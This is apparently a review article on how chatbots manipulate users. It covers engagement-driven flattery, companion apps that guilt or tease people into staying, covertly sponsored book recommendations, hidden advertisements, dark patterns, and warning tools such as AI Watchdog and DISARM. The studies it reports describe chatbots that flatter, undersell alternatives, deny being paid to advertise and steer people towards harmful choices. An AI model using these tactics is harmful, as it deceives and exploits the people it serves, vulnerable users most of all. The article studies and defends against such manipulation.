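Later work with real users has found milder versions of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot partly on the "Love" reactions people gave its messages. It began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" because affectionate goodbyes had attracted such reactions before. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% when the reactions had a large influence on training, and to 2.0% when they had a moderate one.

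*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, reports a similar bias. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. After trying and failing to train directly on such signals, the developers used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

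Real users also seem to reward some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a classifier to flag real conversations for "disempowerment potential", a risk of weakening the user's judgement or control. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. None of these three studies found a model that singled out vulnerable users, but they can't rule it out, because a model that misbehaved with only 2% of people would barely affect averages like these.

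### Guilt and curiosity when users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and extras, so they profit when people stay longer. Many users say goodbye before they leave a chat, as they would with a person, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps respond to these goodbyes.

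Researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, gave no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently build a companion that lets people leave. The test doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies on purpose. Training on user engagement or the characters' personalities could also produce them.

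The researchers then tried the replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and been told to say goodbye. They measured how long each person stayed afterwards. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The table combines the results. Its first column of figures is each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the app test. Some of those replies used more than one tactic.

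| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people stayed, in seconds | Wish to stop using the app, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | n/a | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
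| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. Hinting at one more thing, which plays on the fear of missing out, increased the time they stayed about sixfold, but only to a little over a minute and a half. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement is closer to the increase in messages sent, from 0.23 to 3.6 per person, than to the increase in time.

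In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57, so enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Anger seems to have made people send more messages without making them stay longer, probably because they told the chatbot off and left. Guilt explained none of the effect, even for the companion that claimed to need the user.

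Politeness may have mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. About 43% of the replies were polite, and 75% repeated that the person wanted to leave. Some people reassured the chatbot as they left. When it pretended to grab one person by the arm, they offered to come back that evening.

It is less certain why people delayed leaving than that they did. They rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so someone who had asked what the "one more thing" was might well have reported being curious because they had asked. Participants also said goodbye when instructed, so some may not have wanted to leave. Real users might be harder to delay if they have somewhere to go, and easier if they are lonely and attached to an AI companion.

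The clingy and coercive replies could drive users away. Hinting at one more thing worked best. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them any more inclined to leave the app. A company that cared only about keeping users would have little reason to stop. Sensing the manipulation may give people some defence. According to the HBS AI Institute's notice for a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they sense manipulative intent.

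### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people become attached to an AI over four weeks. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday, and made it more or less friendly by directly adjusting the model's internal calculations. At its friendliest, the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took an interest in the person, while at its least friendly it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of friendliness, and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

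Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more strongly while enjoying it less. The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
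| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

Over the month, people came to like the friendly AI less and the colder one more. People in every group grew sadder about parting with the AI, and this sadness rose slightly faster with the friendly one. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. People also felt less understood each week. Chatting with the friendly AI briefly improved their moods, but this benefit shrank too.

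At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among 1,506 people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but the difference is consistent with the rise in sadness. A single conversation with the friendly AI had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

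Attachment and appeal both peaked when the AI's friendliness was set to about half of the maximum, and the friendliest AI put some people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 is at about 0.3 on a scale where the friendliest setting is 1, already fairly close to the peak. The trial also suggests why approval is a poor guide for training. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, and people overrate a friendly AI most at the start.

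About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one. That implies an increase from roughly 21% to 25%, so most people who show the pattern with a warm AI would have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was about twice as large for people who had a warm AI and also talked about personal matters, with one more person showing the pattern for every 11. The pattern is a warning sign but isn't enough to diagnose dependency, because it is based on small changes in weekly and daily ratings.

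Talking about personal matters did not improve people's emotional health either. After a month, those who had done so were very slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had used the AI only once, which suggests that they missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. The trial covered the general population, so it doesn't establish how these conversations affect people in a mental health crisis. The chatbot also had no product or cause to promote, so the trial doesn't show how much more easily an attached user would give in to one that built up affection to exploit it later, as a romance fraudster does.

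### Months of companionship

Longer or heavier chatbot use is associated with worse outcomes in several studies, but cause and effect are hard to separate. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. These effects were small. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

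*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Surveying people twice accounts for their starting points better than a single survey could, but only 439 users answered the second time. The statistical correction for this works only if the researchers correctly modelled who drops out. Fading friendships might also have led some people both to turn to a companion and to become unhappier.

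Other evidence is more favourable. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users' attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites work that found more loneliness among users of AI companions on average, and a subgroup that became more dependent. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) also finds the literature mixed, and concludes that the effects depend on people's circumstances and how they use the companion. For example, someone may benefit from rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI if they then have it with a friend, but may not if they have it only with the AI.

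AI companions are not necessarily more habit-forming than other entertainment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But attachment can be strong without being a habit. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported reactions resembling grief.

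## Can people tell when an AI is steering them?

Most people don't notice when a chatbot steers them, even when they know it is a chatbot. In a 2026 shopping experiment, 61% of people chose a book that a chatbot had secret instructions to promote, about three times the share expected by chance. Only 22% reported any bias.

Someone in Nadia's position could separately notice that she is talking to an AI, that it is trying to influence her, and which tactic it is using. If she were told that her adviser is a chatbot, she still wouldn't know that the company earns a fee if she invests. If she found out about the fee, she would still have to work out whether the chatbot was exaggerating the fund's returns or leaving out its bad year. The shoppers who used a chatbot all knew it was one, and in other persuasion research nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI and was still persuaded.

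### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

The shopping experiment comes from a Princeton University paper, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 American e-book readers each picked a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A computer secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited the readers no better or worse on average than the others.

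Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five recent models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, which also showed a sponsored book first. Depending on the group, the chatbot described every book neutrally, was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones, or was told to do so without their noticing. Another group was warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.

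Afterwards the researchers asked people whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
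| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference to what people chose, but telling the chatbot to persuade them had a very large effect. The results were similar for all five models.

Detection scores were low mainly because most people noticed no bias. When the chatbot was simply told to persuade, 22.3% of people reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it was also told to hide its intent. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, with accuracy of 80% in the first group and 68% in the second. Once someone suspects a chatbot, it seems fairly easy to work out what it is promoting.

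Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The covert chatbot's advantage over the neutral one was about 60% smaller than the persuading chatbot's, while the share of people who noticed the persuasion fell by only eight percentage points. A company that cared only about sales might not bother to hide the persuasion, since more than three quarters of people missed it even when it was undisguised.

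The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The detection score for that group is surprisingly low, given that the researchers had told everyone about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not consider them when judging the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates how much they knew.

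It is less clear that the steering harmed these shoppers. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, 30% to 39% of people kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they got. People may watch for bias more carefully when choosing a pension. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online, which real shoppers could do.

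People were slightly more willing to give up their books after the researchers revealed which ones were sponsored. In the three persuasion groups, about five more people in every hundred gave up their book. In the search group, about one more in every hundred did, which could be chance.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

Promotion might be easier to spot in a meal plan or a short story than in shopping advice, where people expect a chatbot to recommend products. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this with 179 Americans in *GenAI Advertising*, which appeared in an ACM journal in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. They asked people to use a chatbot for about 11 minutes in all, on tasks such as planning a meal or drafting a cover letter. To advertise, the chatbot inferred each person's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its replies. Some people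 saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements in replies with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised these were advertisements. "I felt like it was just giving suggestions", one participant wrote. Others assumed the chatbot had mentioned the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and reliable. About half of those who were shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it.

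People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated its answers more credible, helpful, relevant and convincing than any other group did, including those who used GPT-4o without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled. The ranking is tentative because each group had only about 30 people.

A language model used as a judge gave different ratings from the participants. On standard test questions, it scored a smaller version of GPT-4o lower in every category with advertisements than without them. If both results hold, advertisements can make answers somewhat worse and still leave people thinking the answers are better.

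One participant wanted a cover letter for a teaching job and received a draft in which the applicant praised the design tool Canva. An employer would have read the advertisement as the applicant's own opinion.

After the researchers brought up advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. A few had already noticed it, and one thought it obvious because most chatbots "do not do that". Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT before, at a time when advertisements in a chatbot were unusual. This chatbot also mentioned products about eight times per conversation. Advertising would probably be harder to notice if it were less frequent and people were used to it.

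### Mistaking manipulation for kindness

People notice much more manipulation when someone asks them to look for it. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, most of them students or recent graduates who used chatbots regularly. Each person read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with two replies side by side, only one of which contained a dark pattern. Without revealing this, the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

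| What the manipulative reply did | People who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Engaged in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Recommended products to someone who had only asked about light and sleep | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Gave a needlessly long answer to a simple coding question | 19 |
| Praised the user lavishly | 17 |
| Reused material without revealing where it came from | 15 |

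People recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, with individuals ranging from two to all 11. The paper also gives an overall rate of 82.9%, which does not fit its counts. People tended to notice when a reply broke a strong social rule, pushed a political or commercial agenda, pried into private matters or wasted their time. Bad experiences also helped, as when one woman spotted invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match its claims. People who rated their own understanding of AI highly were not consistently better at recognising the patterns.

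The patterns that people missed looked like normal chatbot behaviour. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path, and the chatbot replies that it is proud of them. One participant called this reply "heart-warming" and saw it as genuine emotional support. Many people also took the lavish praise for politeness. They expect an assistant to be pleasant, so they have little reason to ask what purpose the praise serves. Long answers also look thorough, especially to people who doubt their own judgement.

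A smaller group recognised a pattern and still accepted or even preferred the reply, because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Better detection would not change much for these people.

In the interviews, 91% of people recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, while only 22% of the Princeton shoppers reported bias from a chatbot that was persuading them. These figures aren't directly comparable. The interviewees were asked to judge each reply, whereas the shoppers were choosing a book and were asked about bias only afterwards. The interviewees also saw products and prices that nobody had requested, while the shoppers had asked for recommendations. Finally, the interviewees could compare the manipulative reply with a version of the same answer without the manipulation.

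### Why a conversation is hard to inspect

Advertisements on a search page occupy their own space, so people can scroll past them, block them or learn to recognise them, although many people still don't. A chatbot doesn't separate promotion from advice in this way. As Salvi and colleagues point out, the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes their descriptions. If Nadia's chatbot writes that the fund "suits someone with your patience", the sentence could be sound advice, a sales pitch or both.

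Chatbots may also do much of their steering through how they describe the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues compared how the persuading chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about the sponsored books and nearly always described them more enthusiastically. They were more likely to add caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books (by 55 percentage points) and to give them flat, perfunctory descriptions (by 42 points). They rarely made outright false claims.

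These two ways of underselling the alternatives predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did. The researchers did not randomly assign the tactics, so a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have led the chatbot to say less about the others. If underselling does work, it is especially hard to catch, because a shopper looking for hype will study the glowing description and pay little attention to the dull one next to it.

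Even a careful reader can't see the most useful evidence, the answer the chatbot would have given without its instructions. If the chatbot describes one book at greater length, a sponsor may have paid for that, or the book may better match what the reader asked for. Salvi and colleagues could distinguish the two because they chose the sponsored books at random and averaged over hundreds of conversations. Nadia can't make that comparison because she has only one conversation, written for her, and no list of sponsors.

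She could put the same question to another company's chatbot and compare the answers. A different fund recommendation might make her suspicious, but honest advisers can also disagree, and the second company may have its own sponsors. Asking the chatbot directly whether it is advertising is even less reliable. In the study by Tang and colleagues, about 18 people asked their chatbot about the advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise and later complained that it had denied this.

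### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

A separate program could watch the conversation on the user's behalf. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one that appears as an animated dog beside the chat and barks when it detects a dark pattern. They tested it on 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and then researched a presentation about social media with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Each task contained one example of each of five dark patterns:

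- sycophancy, such as a compliment on the user's taste followed by a suggestion
- brand bias, such as describing one hotel warmly as "a boutique gem" and another in a single plain sentence
- anthropomorphism, such as claiming to remember the smell of the bread
- sneaking, which here meant slipping in a topic the user had not raised as if it followed from their question
- harmful generation, such as suggesting that the user include clients' names in the presentation

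People could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern. After each of the ten manipulative messages, they also had to make a decision, usually whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. The control group got no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message. The other two groups saw warnings during the conversation, each with the name of the suspected pattern and a prompt to reconsider the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

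| Help from AI Watchdog | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered decisions that went the chatbot's way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four out of five participants flagged none of the ten messages, and no form of help clearly increased flagging. People who knew what to look for could spot the tactics. Two of the researchers used a codebook to code a sample of messages without knowing which were scripted to manipulate, and each found a dark pattern in 88% of the manipulative ones. In other research, though, even trained annotators often agree only weakly about tactics.

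The flags probably understate what people noticed. Someone planning a trip may find a message odd but not bother to flag it. In the warning groups, the dog had already pointed out the problem, so people had less reason to click. When asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, every group gave an average rating between 3 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale, so people were unsure rather than confident that nothing had happened. These ratings also did not differ clearly between groups.

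Of the types of help tested, only the dismissible warning clearly reduced compliance, by 18 percentage points. Half the control group chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot had favoured, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The warning that required a reply did not clearly reduce compliance, but the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. With 30 people per group, the study could also have missed moderate benefits from the briefings.

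The warning may have worked by making people wary of the chatbot in general. In the group that could dismiss the dog, it barked about 13 times per person, about four of them at messages with no scripted manipulation. The compliance figures cover only the decisions the chatbot tried to steer, so they don't show whether people also turned down more of its ordinary suggestions. If the warning made people reject good advice as well as bad, it would be less useful than the 18 points suggest.

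Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it are distinct. The dismissible warning made people less likely to follow the chatbot's suggestions, but they did not flag messages more often. The briefings showed some signs of the opposite pattern, as people who received them flagged the most messages but their compliance fell less. People who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot's suggestions.

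The comparison between individual tactics is weaker evidence. People flagged 14% of the anthropomorphic messages, the most of any tactic, and went along with 73% of the suggestions that came with them. These figures don't show that people noticed the tactic and gave in anyway, because the flagged messages could all have been among the 27% whose suggestions people refused.

Accepting a chatbot's suggestion doesn't prove that the tactic worked, either. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but no group received the same suggestions without it, and many would presumably have accepted a sensible idea for a trip to Paris anyway. The hotel choice is a better test, because one hotel was more expensive and had a lower rating. Brand bias, the tactic used there, had the lowest success rate, at 29%. People may find a slanted description easier to resist when they can compare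 two named options.

An earlier experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe provides better evidence that recognition isn't enough. People who had correctly identified that an assistant was steering their consumer choices still frequently picked the option it promoted. Some may have failed to resist, while others may have decided they wanted that option anyway.

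## How do people respond when an AI pushes them, and who yields most?

When a chatbot steers people towards a harmful choice, most either continue the conversation as normal or argue with its suggestions. Few question its motives, even after being warned that it may be manipulating them. Such warnings can still protect people. In an experiment with 488 people, flagging the chatbot's tactics reduced its effect on beliefs from 15.3 points to 3.3.

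### Exposing the tactics as they happen

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat window called DISARM that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. American participants first rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how true they thought eight statements were and how confident they were in each rating. The software then offered each person two to four topics on which their ratings were lowest, and they picked the one they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about.

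Each participant sent seven to ten messages to the same chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden objective. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. It could choose from the 17 tactics in the PUPPET classification, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It used at most one tactic per reply and had instructions to back off when the person resisted.

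A computer randomly assigned 250 people to an ordinary chat window and 238 to DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, people in the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might influence the reader, and what hidden incentive it might serve. People could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label. The window included no instructions on how to respond.

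| Outcome | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's objective, in points | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence, in points | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trusted that it had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Found it ethical (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Found it capable (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Found its advice biased (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Planned to act on at least some of its advice (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

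The flags reduced the belief shift by 12 points, or 78% (margin of error about 8 to 16 points). Without the flags, the average belief rose from 37 to 53, moving the group from leaning against the statement to leaning slightly towards it. With the flags, it rose from 36 to 39.

Neither shift cleanly measures the chatbot's effect, because no group talked to an honest chatbot. The software steered people towards statements they had rated unusually low, and such ratings tend to drift upwards the second time even if nothing happens in between. If 3 points of the rise in each group were drift, the flags would have removed almost all of the chatbot's effect. Drift should affect both groups equally, so it does not explain the 12-point gap between them. But people who had just read several notices about manipulation may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which could have exaggerated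 the gap.

Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, though beliefs had barely moved among people with flags. People without flags therefore became surer of a belief that a manipulative chatbot had just changed.

Smith and colleagues point out that the flags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than their willingness to follow its advice. But the question was about acting on "at least some" of the advice, and a chatbot that used at most one tactic per reply presumably gave some harmless advice too, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people knowingly follow advisers they distrust.

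At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Both groups then rated its advice lower, but even after learning this, people who had not seen flags were more willing to act on the advice (3.6) than those who had (2.8). Both groups also came to see AI assistants in general as less honest about their aims, by about half a point on the seven-point scale.

The experiment doesn't show which part of DISARM caused the effect, since everyone in the group got the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together. It also doesn't show how the flags would affect people's responses to an honest chatbot's advice.

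### What people wrote back

Three of the researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group into 16 strategies. They agreed closely when they coded the same conversations (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages in the table overlap because a message could fit more than one strategy.

| Type of response | Strategy | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance (40.5%) | Cooperating | 38.8% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
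| | Replying briefly and passively | 10.1% | "just declining" |
| Arguing with the content (28.4%) | Questioning the logic | 12.7% | "Do they sell my data?" |
| | Citing their own situation or values | 12.0% | "i think they are trying to get into my phone" |
| | Giving a counterexample | 3.9% | Naming a case that contradicts the chatbot's claim |
| | Asking for proof | 1.1% | "Provide citations." |
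| Challenging its motives (4.6%) | Pointing out a pattern of bias | 3.2% | "it feels like you are steering me to only that option" |
| | Asking whether it is manipulating them | 1.1% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |
| | Telling it to stop manipulating | 0.4% | "I need objective advice, not flattery" |
| Redirecting it (24.0%) | Asking for something more specific | 11.8% | "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs" |
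| | Refusing a suggestion | 6.6% | "I'm good with the paper" |
| | Asking for other perspectives | 5.5% | "what are the other ways?" |
| | Rejecting a style of argument | 1.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
| Showing emotion (7.0%) | Expressing disbelief | 5.4% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| | Expressing discomfort | 1.0% | "I fear that personal information will be kept and shared" |
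| | Responding with hostility | 0.7% | "go eff yourself" |

People disputed the content of the chatbot's messages about six times as often as they questioned its motives, even though a notice had told them about the manipulation and each tag offered an explanation of the motive. They may have found it more natural to answer the last message than to accuse the chatbot, much as many users of companion apps stay polite when a chatbot tries to stop them from leaving. Or they may have seen no point in confronting software about its motives.

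The 40.5% figure probably overstates how passive people were after the warning. Each person sent about eight messages, and the first flags appeared only after the chatbot's third reply, so many of the 1,927 messages came before any warning. Smith and colleagues didn't code the messages of people who weren't shown flags, so we can't tell whether the flags led people to resist more openly or only made them harder to convince.

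Some of the categories are also debatable. "Just declining" is a refusal, but it counts as no resistance because it is so brief. Asking for the names of specific stocks counts as redirecting the chatbot, though the person may be preparing to follow its advice.

### Does pushing back protect people?

People who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less. For each person in the DISARM group, Smith and colleagues calculated what share of the person's messages fell into each of the five types, then compared these shares with the person's belief shift.

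| Type of response | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|
| No resistance | +0.28 |
| Showing emotion | −0.22 |
| Arguing with the content | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot | −0.13 |
| Challenging its motives | −0.08 (could be chance) |

These correlations are weak. The strongest accounts for about 8% of the variation in how much people's beliefs shifted, and the correlation for redirecting disappeared when the researchers used a different statistical method. Conversation length made no difference.

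The correlations also don't show that pushing back protects anyone, because people chose their own responses. Someone who thinks the advice is bad will argue with it and keep their original opinion, even if arguing has no effect. Someone the chatbot has already convinced has no reason to argue. The chatbot also followed instructions to ease off when people resisted, so those who argued may have faced less manipulation afterward.

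Challenging the chatbot's motives had no clear link with which way people's beliefs moved, but people who did it more changed less in either direction (−0.15). Few messages challenged its motives, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Randomly assigning people to confront the chatbot, argue with it or just continue would test this much better.

Real chatbots may not back off as this one did. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its answer more strongly the harder they challenged it. If Nadia said the fund sounded risky, her chatbot might reply with three more arguments for buying it.

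### Flags that came from the manipulator

The biggest limit of the DISARM experiment is that the flags came from the chatbot's own plans, not from reading the conversation. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic and the hidden incentive it would use, and the chat window showed both to the person. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of flags without also testing a detector, but a company secretly manipulating its customers would be unlikely to show them its chatbot's plans.

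An independent tool would have to recognise tactics from the text alone, which proved very difficult. When two of the researchers separately labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model used as a classifier barely agreed with them (0.010 to 0.106), and the researchers abandoned it.

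The low agreement between people is the more fundamental problem, because a better classifier can't simply learn the right answers if careful readers disagree about what they are. The disagreement also casts some doubt on the flags, since a chatbot might plan to use flattery and then write a reply that few readers would find flattering. But in interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, nobody rejected a flag outright, and several felt that the flags named something they had already sensed.

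The 78% reduction therefore probably shows what flags can achieve when they are based on inside information. Less accurate flags might protect people almost as well if people respond to the general warning rather than the details. But such flags would then also put people off good advice, which would make them hard to recommend.

### Do people argue less with an AI?

People may resist persuasion less simply because they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade each person of the opposite view.

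People who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, ran the experiments with Jung. They believe arguing strengthens people's existing views by making them think of new reasons to hold them. A customer, for example, may see no point in telling a chatbot why she prefers her bank account, and so never remind herself of her reasons.

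In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people have less reason to argue with something whose mind they think they can't change. Three variations of the experiment support this explanation:

- When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank.
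- The same happened when people had an explicit goal of persuading their partner.
- When people read a one-way message that they could not answer, the AI's advantage disappeared.

These are good tests because each changes a different part of the explanation. But Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so the advantage could be large or barely noticeable.

In a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether or not people knew it was an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. The result held even when the researchers assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their mind. People who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, which might mean they put less effort into their replies.

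The topics may explain the difference. Anyone can defend morning exercise from their own experience, so a person's willingness to argue could matter a lot. A conspiracy believer faced with a lot of specific counter-evidence may soon run out of replies, however much they want to argue. Nobody has tested this by including both topics in one experiment.

Other evidence tentatively suggests that people are more open to persuasion by an AI. Reason reports that in Salvi and colleagues' debates testing GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. The researchers suggest that losing to a machine hurts the ego less. But participants were only guessing whether they faced an AI, and a fluent, well-informed opponent may have been both more persuasive and easier to mistake for one.

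People were more receptive to a message they disagreed with when told it came from an AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Tormala and Lu, described in Stanford University, 2025). This is somewhat at odds with Tomaino's finding that AI's advantage disappears for one-way messages. Perhaps people are more willing to consider an AI's message but no more convinced by it.

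Making an AI seem more human could reduce its influence. For a doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, Sidney Scott-Sharoni had people answer questions, see an AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. According to *Неожиданный эффект*, a Russian news report from Rambler, people changed their answers less often the more human the AI seemed, although they liked the human-like versions better. The same pattern appeared when a voice assistant gave its opinion on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. Scott-Sharoni suggests that people see machines as more objective.

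### When an AI disagrees with a personal choice

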